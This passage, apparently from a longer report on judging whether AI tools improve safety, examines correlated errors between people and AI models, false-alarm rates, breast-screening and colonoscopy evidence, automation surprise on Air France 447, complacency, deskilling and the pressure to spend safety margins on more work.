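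The number is debatable. The 2016 guidance identified 15 wage studies that used good data on deaths at work and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It excluded two others, at about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to nearly $13 million. The guidance also applies one value regardless of age, income or type of risk, and warns that the method is not valid for large risks.

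In 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value of a statistical life for children. A 2026 Federal Register notice records the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that there was "no sound rationale" for the Commission's approach. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates values from $45,000 to $18.3 million across 189 countries, with lower values in poorer countries because people with less money pay less for safety. An airline that applied local values could justify a riskier AI on routes between poor countries than on routes between rich ones. Using a single value avoids that result, but it may direct a poor country's money towards safety measures that its people would not choose to buy.

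A decision can still trade lives against money when nobody puts a dollar value on the lives. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the dollar value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* objects that health becomes less prominent in the decision when costs to business appear in dollars with no figure for health beside them. An operator considering an AI can report the deaths prevented, the deaths added and the money saved on separate lines before combining them. Readers of the 8.6 figure could then see that the case for the tool depends on a minute of flying time, and that the tool would kill 71 more people a year than it saves.

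## When the AI is an extra check: shared failures and false alarms

An AI that checks work people already check seems like the safest kind of addition, because an error has to get past both to do harm. Even an AI that misses more errors than the person can help. Suppose a technician misses 20 percent of hazards and a program misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 6 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.3), so the program catches 70 percent of the hazards the technician misses.

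Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument in reply to a laboratory-safety test whose makers had called current AI models unsafe because they failed to spot more than 70 percent of hazards. People miss hazards when they are tired, absorbed in something else or used to the danger. Software doesn't tire, so Radpour expects it to miss different hazards, and projects these results:

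| | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert person, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Alert person, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Tired person on a night shift, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The last column multiplies the other two, which is correct only if the misses are independent. If a technician misses 20 percent and an AI misses 30, the true combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if the AI catches everything the technician overlooks, to 20 percent, if it catches none of it. Radpour agrees that the overlap between human and AI errors matters more than the accuracy of either, and wants benchmarks to measure that overlap, but the table assumes a value for it.

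Voting among several AI models extends the same idea. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Lyzr, describes a system that gives a task to five cheap models, each wrong 5 percent of the time, and keeps the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least three models err on the same task, which happens about 0.11 percent of the time if their errors are independent. When a vote is close, the system consults up to 13 models, and the paper reports 3.4 errors per million, the "six sigma" standard in manufacturing.

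The paper also has a formula for correlated errors, and it undermines the result:

> error rate of the vote ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × p

Here p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Patel and colleagues put ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p at 5 percent, the last term of the formula alone is 0.4 percent, or 4,000 errors per million, however many models vote. This is an upper limit, so the true rate may be lower, but the formula does not guarantee a rate a thousand times smaller. The paper nevertheless concludes that voting would tolerate a correlation of 0.99, because it solves the formula the wrong way round. Solved correctly for 13 models, the formula gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

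### Shared misses set the limit

In a very safe operation, people might miss only one fault in 1,000 before AI is added. If the AI misses one in 100 and its misses are independent of theirs, one fault in 100,000 gets past both.

A shared failure is a failure of two safeguards from the same cause or on the same cases (engineers say common-cause failure). Suppose now that the AI also misses a tenth of the faults that people miss, for the same reason, perhaps because both depend on one faulty sensor. It catches 99 percent of the rest. Then:

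> share of faults that both miss = 1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1 in 9,200

That is eleven times worse than if the failures were independent. The table gives the result for other amounts of overlap, and for an AI that is ten times better at catching faults outside the overlap.

| Human misses that the AI shares | AI misses 1 in 100 of the rest | AI misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
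| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Once a tenth of the misses are shared, a tenfold better AI makes almost no difference. An operator would do better to spend money on finding out what causes the shared misses.

Even so, one in 9,200 is far better than the one in 1,000 that gets through without the AI. People would have to become about nine times as likely to miss a fault before the operation was worse off. Complacency, meaning that people check less than they should because a machine is checking too, would have to be extreme to cause such an increase.

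This comfortable margin depends on the AI covering everything that people check. If it covers only 30 percent of the faults and people check all of them less carefully, a 36 percent rise in the number they miss cancels the benefit, because nothing backs them up on the other 70 percent.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A second checker bought from a different company may still miss the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one multiple-choice test with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random choice would have given 33 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid shared misses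 by pairing the two best models on the market.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The average model answered about 75 percent of the questions correctly. If 15 such models made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. The actual vote was right 84 percent of the time, less often than the best single model, which scored 90.5 percent. Part of the shortfall comes from letting many weak models outvote a few strong ones, and a few questions were unfair, such as those about a document the models never saw. But at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, and the vote did not always choose it. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), voting among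 17 image-reading models scored 86.70 percent, slightly above the best single model's 86.29 percent.

Human forecasters seem to differ more from one another than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

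In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for this problem in software by having 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately. The programs failed together much more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and switching models would not remove the ambiguity.

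Voting still helped considerably. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a vote among three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain independent programs would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30 percent.

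Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them fail. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2 percent of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. The figure rests on only 17 problems, and some of those may reflect errors in the answer key or the automatic marking, which Chen had already corrected once. Whatever the exact figure, voting cannot correct a case that every model gets wrong.

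Using different inputs for each check may do more to prevent shared failures than using different makers. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of aircraft that measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so conditions that mislead one instrument may not affect the others. An AI that reads the same screen as the controller will receive the same errors. Even separate inputs don't guarantee independence, because moisture or violent shaking can damage several instruments at once.

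### When the extra safeguard causes the accident

An extra check can cause accidents as well as fail to prevent them. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary, very unreliable aircraft. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Otherwise, the aircraft can fly as long as one engine works. With two engines, the chance of a disaster is 2.8 percent. With four, the chance that all of them stop is almost zero, but twice as many engines could explode, so the chance of a disaster rises to 3.9 percent. Boeing used a similar argument, with very different numbers, to claim that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would have been with four.

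An AI check can cause an accident if its mistakes lead to action, just as an extra engine can explode. Examples include a monitor that gives a pilot a false command to climb and a program with access to two control systems that engineers had carefully kept separate.

Two safeguards also need something to decide between them when they disagree. On an airliner, a supervising system recognises that an engine has failed, cuts its fuel and adjusts the rudder. Giving that system a backup would require another system to choose between the two, so at some point a single component has to work. If a controller considers a run safe and the AI disagrees, the rule for settling the disagreement is such a component, and it deserves as much scrutiny as the AI.

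In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to the extra guards sent to American nuclear plants after the September 11 attacks. Any new guard might be the insider who helps the attackers. Guards may also leave the work to one another, which Sagan called social shirking, and people who feel well protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation. Downer sees overcompensation in the Challenger disaster, because NASA knew that the shuttle's seals were troublesome but took comfort in each having a backup.

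Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding more might still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including failures from a common cause. A simulation can show that extra guards could backfire, but not how often they do at real plants. I think Bunn's argument is generally the stronger one, and that it is also a reason not to dismiss AI checks on principle.

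*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) points out that when a second barrier prevents an accident, people rarely notice that the first one failed. The first barrier can then deteriorate for years. This further problem is easier to avoid because software can record every error it catches. An operator who reviews those records would learn more about the first barrier than before the AI was added.

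### One real alarm in a hundred

Radpour regards a false alarm as friction and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. That is fair for a single alarm, but a very safe operation can have so many false alarms for each real one that people overlook the real ones. Suppose that one run in 100,000 in the invented operation has a dangerous fault, and that the AI detects 99 percent of these faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of normal runs.

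| | Runs a year | Alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| With a fault | 100 | 99 |
| Without a fault | 9,999,900 | 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 100 is real, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise that the system catches 99 percent of faults and raises no alarm on 99.9 percent of normal runs. To make half the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut false alarms to about a hundredth of their current number. Making the AI less sensitive would remove some of them, but it would usually also make the AI miss more faults.

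The alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of a fault from one in 100,000 to one in 100. A second look that takes a few seconds is well worth taking, but an expensive or dangerous response may not be. The operation has only one accident a year, so staff already catch nearly all of these faults. Suppose the alarm prevents 0.15 accidents a year, as the AI did in the earlier comparison. Staff must then respond to about 67,000 alarms for each accident prevented, and if even one needless response in 67,000 causes an accident, the benefit is gone.

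People also adapt to how often an alarm is right. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers' work on a task with alarms that were real 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Most volunteers responded about as often as the alarms were real. If the pattern held at 1 percent, people would ignore nearly every alarm, including the real ones. But 1 percent is far below the rates tested, and a pilot has stronger reasons to respond than a volunteer. Still, experienced crews do discount instruments with a bad reputation. Downer notes that the crew shut down the wrong engine before the 1989 crash at Kegworth in England, and that the pilot disregarded vibration gauges that could have revealed the mistake, because such gauges were widely thought unreliable.

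People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without alarms. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancer cases to the ordinary work of a breast clinic. The radiologists missed 30 percent of them there, but 12 percent when the same cases made up half of a test set.

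An AI can strengthen or weaken the rare-target effect. Someone whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes will probably catch a smaller share of them as the AI improves, because there are fewer to find. But an AI that sorts cases by risk can give people a set in which targets are less rare.

### Breast screening, then and now

Breast screening is an unusually good test of extra checks, because researchers eventually learn about many of the cancers that everybody missed. In 1998, US regulators approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, radiologists were using it on 74 percent of mammograms by 2008.

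*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 they read without it. Neither study assigned the software at random.

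In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI took the place of a second human reader for most women in one of the two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for almost 106,000 women who entered between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest.

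In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Fenton and colleagues, specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman and colleagues, specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
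| MASAI, sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| MASAI, specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivities are comparable only within a study, because missed cancers had two years to appear in MASAI and one year in the US studies. In the 2007 study, the rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity was real and meant about 30 more false recalls per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by a fifth. The 2015 study found no benefit, and among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it. These radiologists may have searched less carefully where the software had left no mark.

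The higher sensitivity in MASAI comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next one, fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, and chance could explain that difference. The European panel still thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

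The trial's main purpose was to show that the AI did not make interval cancers much more common. The limit was a 20 percent increase, and the results ruled out an increase above 18 percent. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Matching the old standard with little more than half the work is a considerable achievement, even if the AI prevented no interval cancers.

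The older software produced far more false marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked an average of 2.8 places per woman and put at least one mark on 82 percent of the women without cancer. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the software marks all six, about one marked woman in 140 has cancer, which is close to the one in 100 of the invented alarm. In that study's difficult cases, nineteen radiologists found 42 percent of the cancers with the software and 32 percent without it, but they recalled 24 percent of the healthy women instead of 17 percent. In MASAI, by contrast, about three in ten of the women radiologists recalled had cancer.

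In MASAI, the AI also directed the second reader to the women most likely to have cancer, instead of adding marks to every image for a lone reader to dismiss. This should have reduced the rare-target effect too. Better image recognition surely contributed, and the Swedish practice of recalling few women may have as well. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors, and part of the contrast may come from comparing a randomised trial with observational studies.

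False-alarm rates don't transfer reliably between places either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 British sites, where the live mammograms differed enough from the earlier test images that the threshold for flagging a case needed recalibrating.

Screening data also give a rough measure of the misses that people and AI share. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the kind of software used in MASAI. The older version gave its top risk score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers, which people had not found, the figures were 45.0 and 44.5 percent. The newer version improved only on the cancers that radiologists were already finding, much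 as one would expect from the table of shared misses.

Many interval cancers, however, were probably invisible or not yet there at the time of screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw nothing abnormal in 69 percent. People and software making the same mistake therefore doesn't explain the whole overlap, although the second check fails to help the woman in either case.

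One way to reduce overlap is to keep the AI from influencing the people it checks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If only the AI raised a concern, the case still went to a joint discussion. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than two radiologists alone. This design keeps both radiologists, so it saves less work than MASAI's, but it is much closer to the extra check that the multiplication assumes.

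MASAI's main comparison uses 175 interval cancers, which appeared within a few years because the disease is fairly common. The hypothetical operation has one accident a year, so it would take 175 years to produce as many accidents.

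## How operators and organisations change once the AI is there

An AI that prevents 15 percent of accidents does not reduce the total if the rest become 18 percent more common. This could happen even if the software works correctly, because the people who work with it may get less practice, check less carefully or have fewer colleagues. Psychologists have studied these effects in ordinary automation for more than forty years, and there is some evidence of them with AI from four Polish clinics.

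### Less practice for harder cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to remove them by automating as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that proved too hard to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. Experienced operators can bring an industrial process to a new output level smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when it fails. Taking over is also likely to require more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

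Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time.

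Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

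An advisory tool avoids only some of this. Bainbridge expected that people who follow a computer's advice would react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and would get no practice in thinking.

Suppose one run in 1,000 in the invented operation needs a difficult intervention, and 2,000 operators share the work. Each handles about five a year. If an AI takes over 99 percent of these interventions, each operator handles one every 20 years, and it will be one the AI could not manage.

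Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise in a simulator. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training for such faults can only cover general strategies. An automatic shutdown avoids the problem if stopping is cheap and safe, but stopping is not safe for an aircraft in flight.

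Most of this is reasoning rather than measurement, and it comes mainly from process plants whose operators had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems relied on those operators' skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. An AI may likewise look good in its first few years because the people correcting its mistakes learned the job without it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of the usual remedies, including procedures and training, would work at all if people did not vary how they worked.

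### Automation surprise and Air France 447

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The standard reference, by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), dealt with airline crews. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. They found that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they had less time to recover.

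All of these conditions were present on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected inconsistent readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Messages on the displays listed these consequences, but none identified the airspeed readings as the cause.

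The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Soon afterwards a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, while the pilot kept pulling the nose up. The warning then stopped, although the stall had worsened, because the measured speed was so low that the system treated its angle readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. At least twice, the pilot then pulled up and the warning stopped. The recordings end four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

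The pilot had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, but had made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. On long flights, the autopilot normally does nearly all the flying in between. All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the BEA found that pilots got minimal exposure to stalls when they qualified on an aircraft type and none in later refresher training. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so the BEA thought other crews might also fail to react.

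Nobody can tell from one accident how much of the crew's difficulty came from lack of practice and how much from confusing displays. But an AI would put its operators in a similar position if it handed back control without identifying the reason, or if they didn't know what it could do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX did not know about key differences in a new subsystem before the fatal crashes.

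### Complacency and the dispute over control rooms

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency, the tendency to check a machine too little. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

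These findings suggest that complacency is mostly a way of rationing attention. An operator with six screens has good reason to spend little time on the one that has never been wrong. Telling operators to be more vigilant is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless they also have less other work to do.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis that several of them had published in 2014. It combined 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if a machine does more of a given stage of the work, or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

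| As the degree of automation rises | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation helped with routine work but left people less able to cope when the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. For AI, that is roughly the step from an alarm to an advisory tool, so an advisory tool may bring more of this risk than its modest role suggests. The correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much, so we can't use them to estimate how many more accidents would happen.

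The meta-analysis also included few studies of real operators doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, using realistic procedures and several degrees of computer support. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

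Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the software that guided the crews through their procedures never failed, and better software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, so a crew could score well without knowing whether the valve was open or closed. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. The crews also reported more problems with being out of touch as automation increased. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion.

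I think the reply is right about what the experiment tested, but the result is still useful. Equipment breaks down for many reasons unrelated to the support software, and an AI that helps crews with those breakdowns could reduce the accidents it doesn't prevent directly. The experiment is much less reassuring about an AI that itself recommends the wrong step.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

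Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. The best-known study of deskilling from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials consistently find that doctors detect more growths, especially very small ones, while using the software.

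In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
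|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Advanced adenomas found per 100 examinations | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. According to The Hospitalist, it fell in every centre, but by very different amounts. The last row is calculated from the averages in the same article. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, as before. The lost detections may have been mostly smaller growths, but the doctors found only 40 to 50 advanced adenomas in each period, too few to rule out a decline in those as well.

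*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling beyond the Polish study. It points out that the study didn't randomly assign doctors to AI, so the season, a change in the patients or some other trend could explain the drop. Even if AI did cause it, three months seems a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching carefully, which might come back quickly once the AI was gone.

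If the drop was real and due to the AI, it could cancel much of the benefit. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared 12,214 examinations that used AI with 5,390 that didn't. The detection rate was 29.5 percent with AI and 27.3 percent without it, but the rate for advanced adenomas was no higher with AI. If AI adds 2.2 percentage points when doctors use it, and the same doctors do 6 points worse without it than they did before it was introduced, a hospital would have to use AI in 73 percent of examinations just to match its old detection rate. These figures come from different hospitals, so the calculation is only an illustration.

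AI might also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result. Still, a beginner may learn where to look by seeing every growth marked, while an expert has less to gain from the marks and could lose the habit of searching without them.

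### When a better tool is more dangerous

People quickly learn to double-check a tool that is often wrong, but if a tool is almost always right, they may stop checking it before it is reliable enough to go unchecked. The table shows how this could happen in the invented operation, again with 2,000 operators. The miss rates are also invented, and the table assumes that other safeguards stop 999 of every 1,000 errors that operators miss.

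| How often the AI errs | Errors each operator meets | Errors that operators miss | New accidents per 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 runs | Five a year | 1% | 1 |
| Once in 10,000 runs | One every two years | 20% | 2 |
| Once in a million runs | One every 200 years | 100% | 0.1 |

The break-even rate for this operation is 1.5 new accidents per 100 million runs. The least accurate AI causes fewer than that, so it saves lives overall. The middle one makes a tenth as many errors but causes twice as many accidents and does net harm. The most accurate AI is the safest of the three, even if nobody checks it. An operator who improves a tool step by step may therefore have to pass through a dangerous stage before reaching a safe one.

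A tenfold improvement backfires only if people become more than ten times as likely to miss an error. In the earlier experiments on visual search, volunteers were only about four times as likely to miss a target when targets became fifty times rarer. If people responded to AI errors in the same way, the better tool would nearly always be safer.

The change could be larger in real work than in those experiments, where the volunteers knew that their only job was to search and targets kept appearing. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI and how much they have good reason to. Each satisfactory result encourages more reliance, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper is a perspective without new data, so it does not establish how large the gap becomes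 in practice. Managers probably cause the largest changes. Someone who becomes less attentive may still catch most errors, but if a manager removes the check because the AI has a good record, the share of errors missed can go from 1 percent to 100 percent in a day.

### Spending the safety margin

Forrester's *Beware The Automation Paradox* cites a "law of stretched systems", under which every system operates at its capacity and people use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace. Similarly, airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that when training methods improved, economic pressure led airlines to train pilots to the same standard in less time rather than to a higher standard in the same time. People also seemed to expect more automation to reduce spending on expertise, although each new system gave pilots more to learn.

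Using an AI's safety benefit to do more isn't necessarily wrong. If the AI in the invented operation prevents 15 percent of accidents and traffic then grows by 18 percent, the number of accidents returns to one a year, but each passenger is still 15 percent safer than before and more people get to travel. The result is much worse if the operator fits in the extra traffic by running aircraft or trains closer together, because this raises the accident rate of every run and may cancel the whole 15 percent reduction.

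Cutting staff can do more damage than adding traffic. Suppose reviewers stop 99 percent of an AI's dangerous errors, and a smaller, busier team would stop 85 percent. Fifteen times as many errors then get through, although the AI is just as accurate as before. If the decision to add the AI relied on the 99 percent figure, the operator should treat cutting reviewers as a change to the safety system and reassess it.

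Fewer people may also report problems. Woods and Sarter found that breakdowns between crews and automation occasionally happen on ordinary flights, mostly without consequences, and that the same kinds of breakdown contribute to accidents, so reports of the harmless ones are a valuable early warning. But when they raised such cases with designers, some replied that the system had "performed as designed" or blamed erratic human behaviour. An organisation that accepts those answers will record an operator's mistake and learn little about the tool.

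Air France 447 shows how incident reports can fail even in an industry that collects a lot of them. Airlines, the manufacturer and regulators already knew that ice crystals could block the airspeed probes, and they had begun to replace some of the probes. They considered the remaining risk under control because a procedure existed and earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths, but they did not recognise that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. The BEA adds that crews' reports were often too imprecise to analyse, and that the authority struggled to pick out the important ones because it received so many, of such varying severity.

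Overconfidence in a machine's design can lead people to discount incidents, as Kroll and colleagues say happened with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. They also describe "no bad news" cultures, which they consider common in information technology. The claim that AI will weaken reporting is an inference from such cases, not a measured result. But a controller who rejects a bad recommendation in two seconds has little reason to file a report, so the software should log every rejection and somebody should review a sample.

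### What an assessor should measure

Most vendors can provide figures for how well people perform with the AI. The assessor should check that these come from ordinary staff with their usual workload, since complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. Staff in a short trial still have all their old skills, so the assessor should repeat the measurement after several months and again when many staff have never worked without the AI.

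Organisations need to measure operators' performance before introducing an AI, because no later study can recover that baseline. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28 percent of patients before they had AI, and now find them in 25 percent with it and 22 percent without it. Detection has fallen by 3 percentage points even with the AI, but comparing only the two current figures would make the AI appear to have raised it by 3 points.

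Any loss of skill matters more when people often have to work without the AI. Suppose the AI in the invented operation reduces accidents by 15 percent whenever it is running. If it is unavailable in 1 percent of runs, accidents in those runs would have to become about 16 times as common as before the AI was added to cancel the benefit. If it is unavailable in 10 percent, they would have to become slightly more than twice as common. Outages may also coincide with difficult conditions, as they did on Air France 447, so the assessor should test unaided performance on difficult runs as well as average ones.

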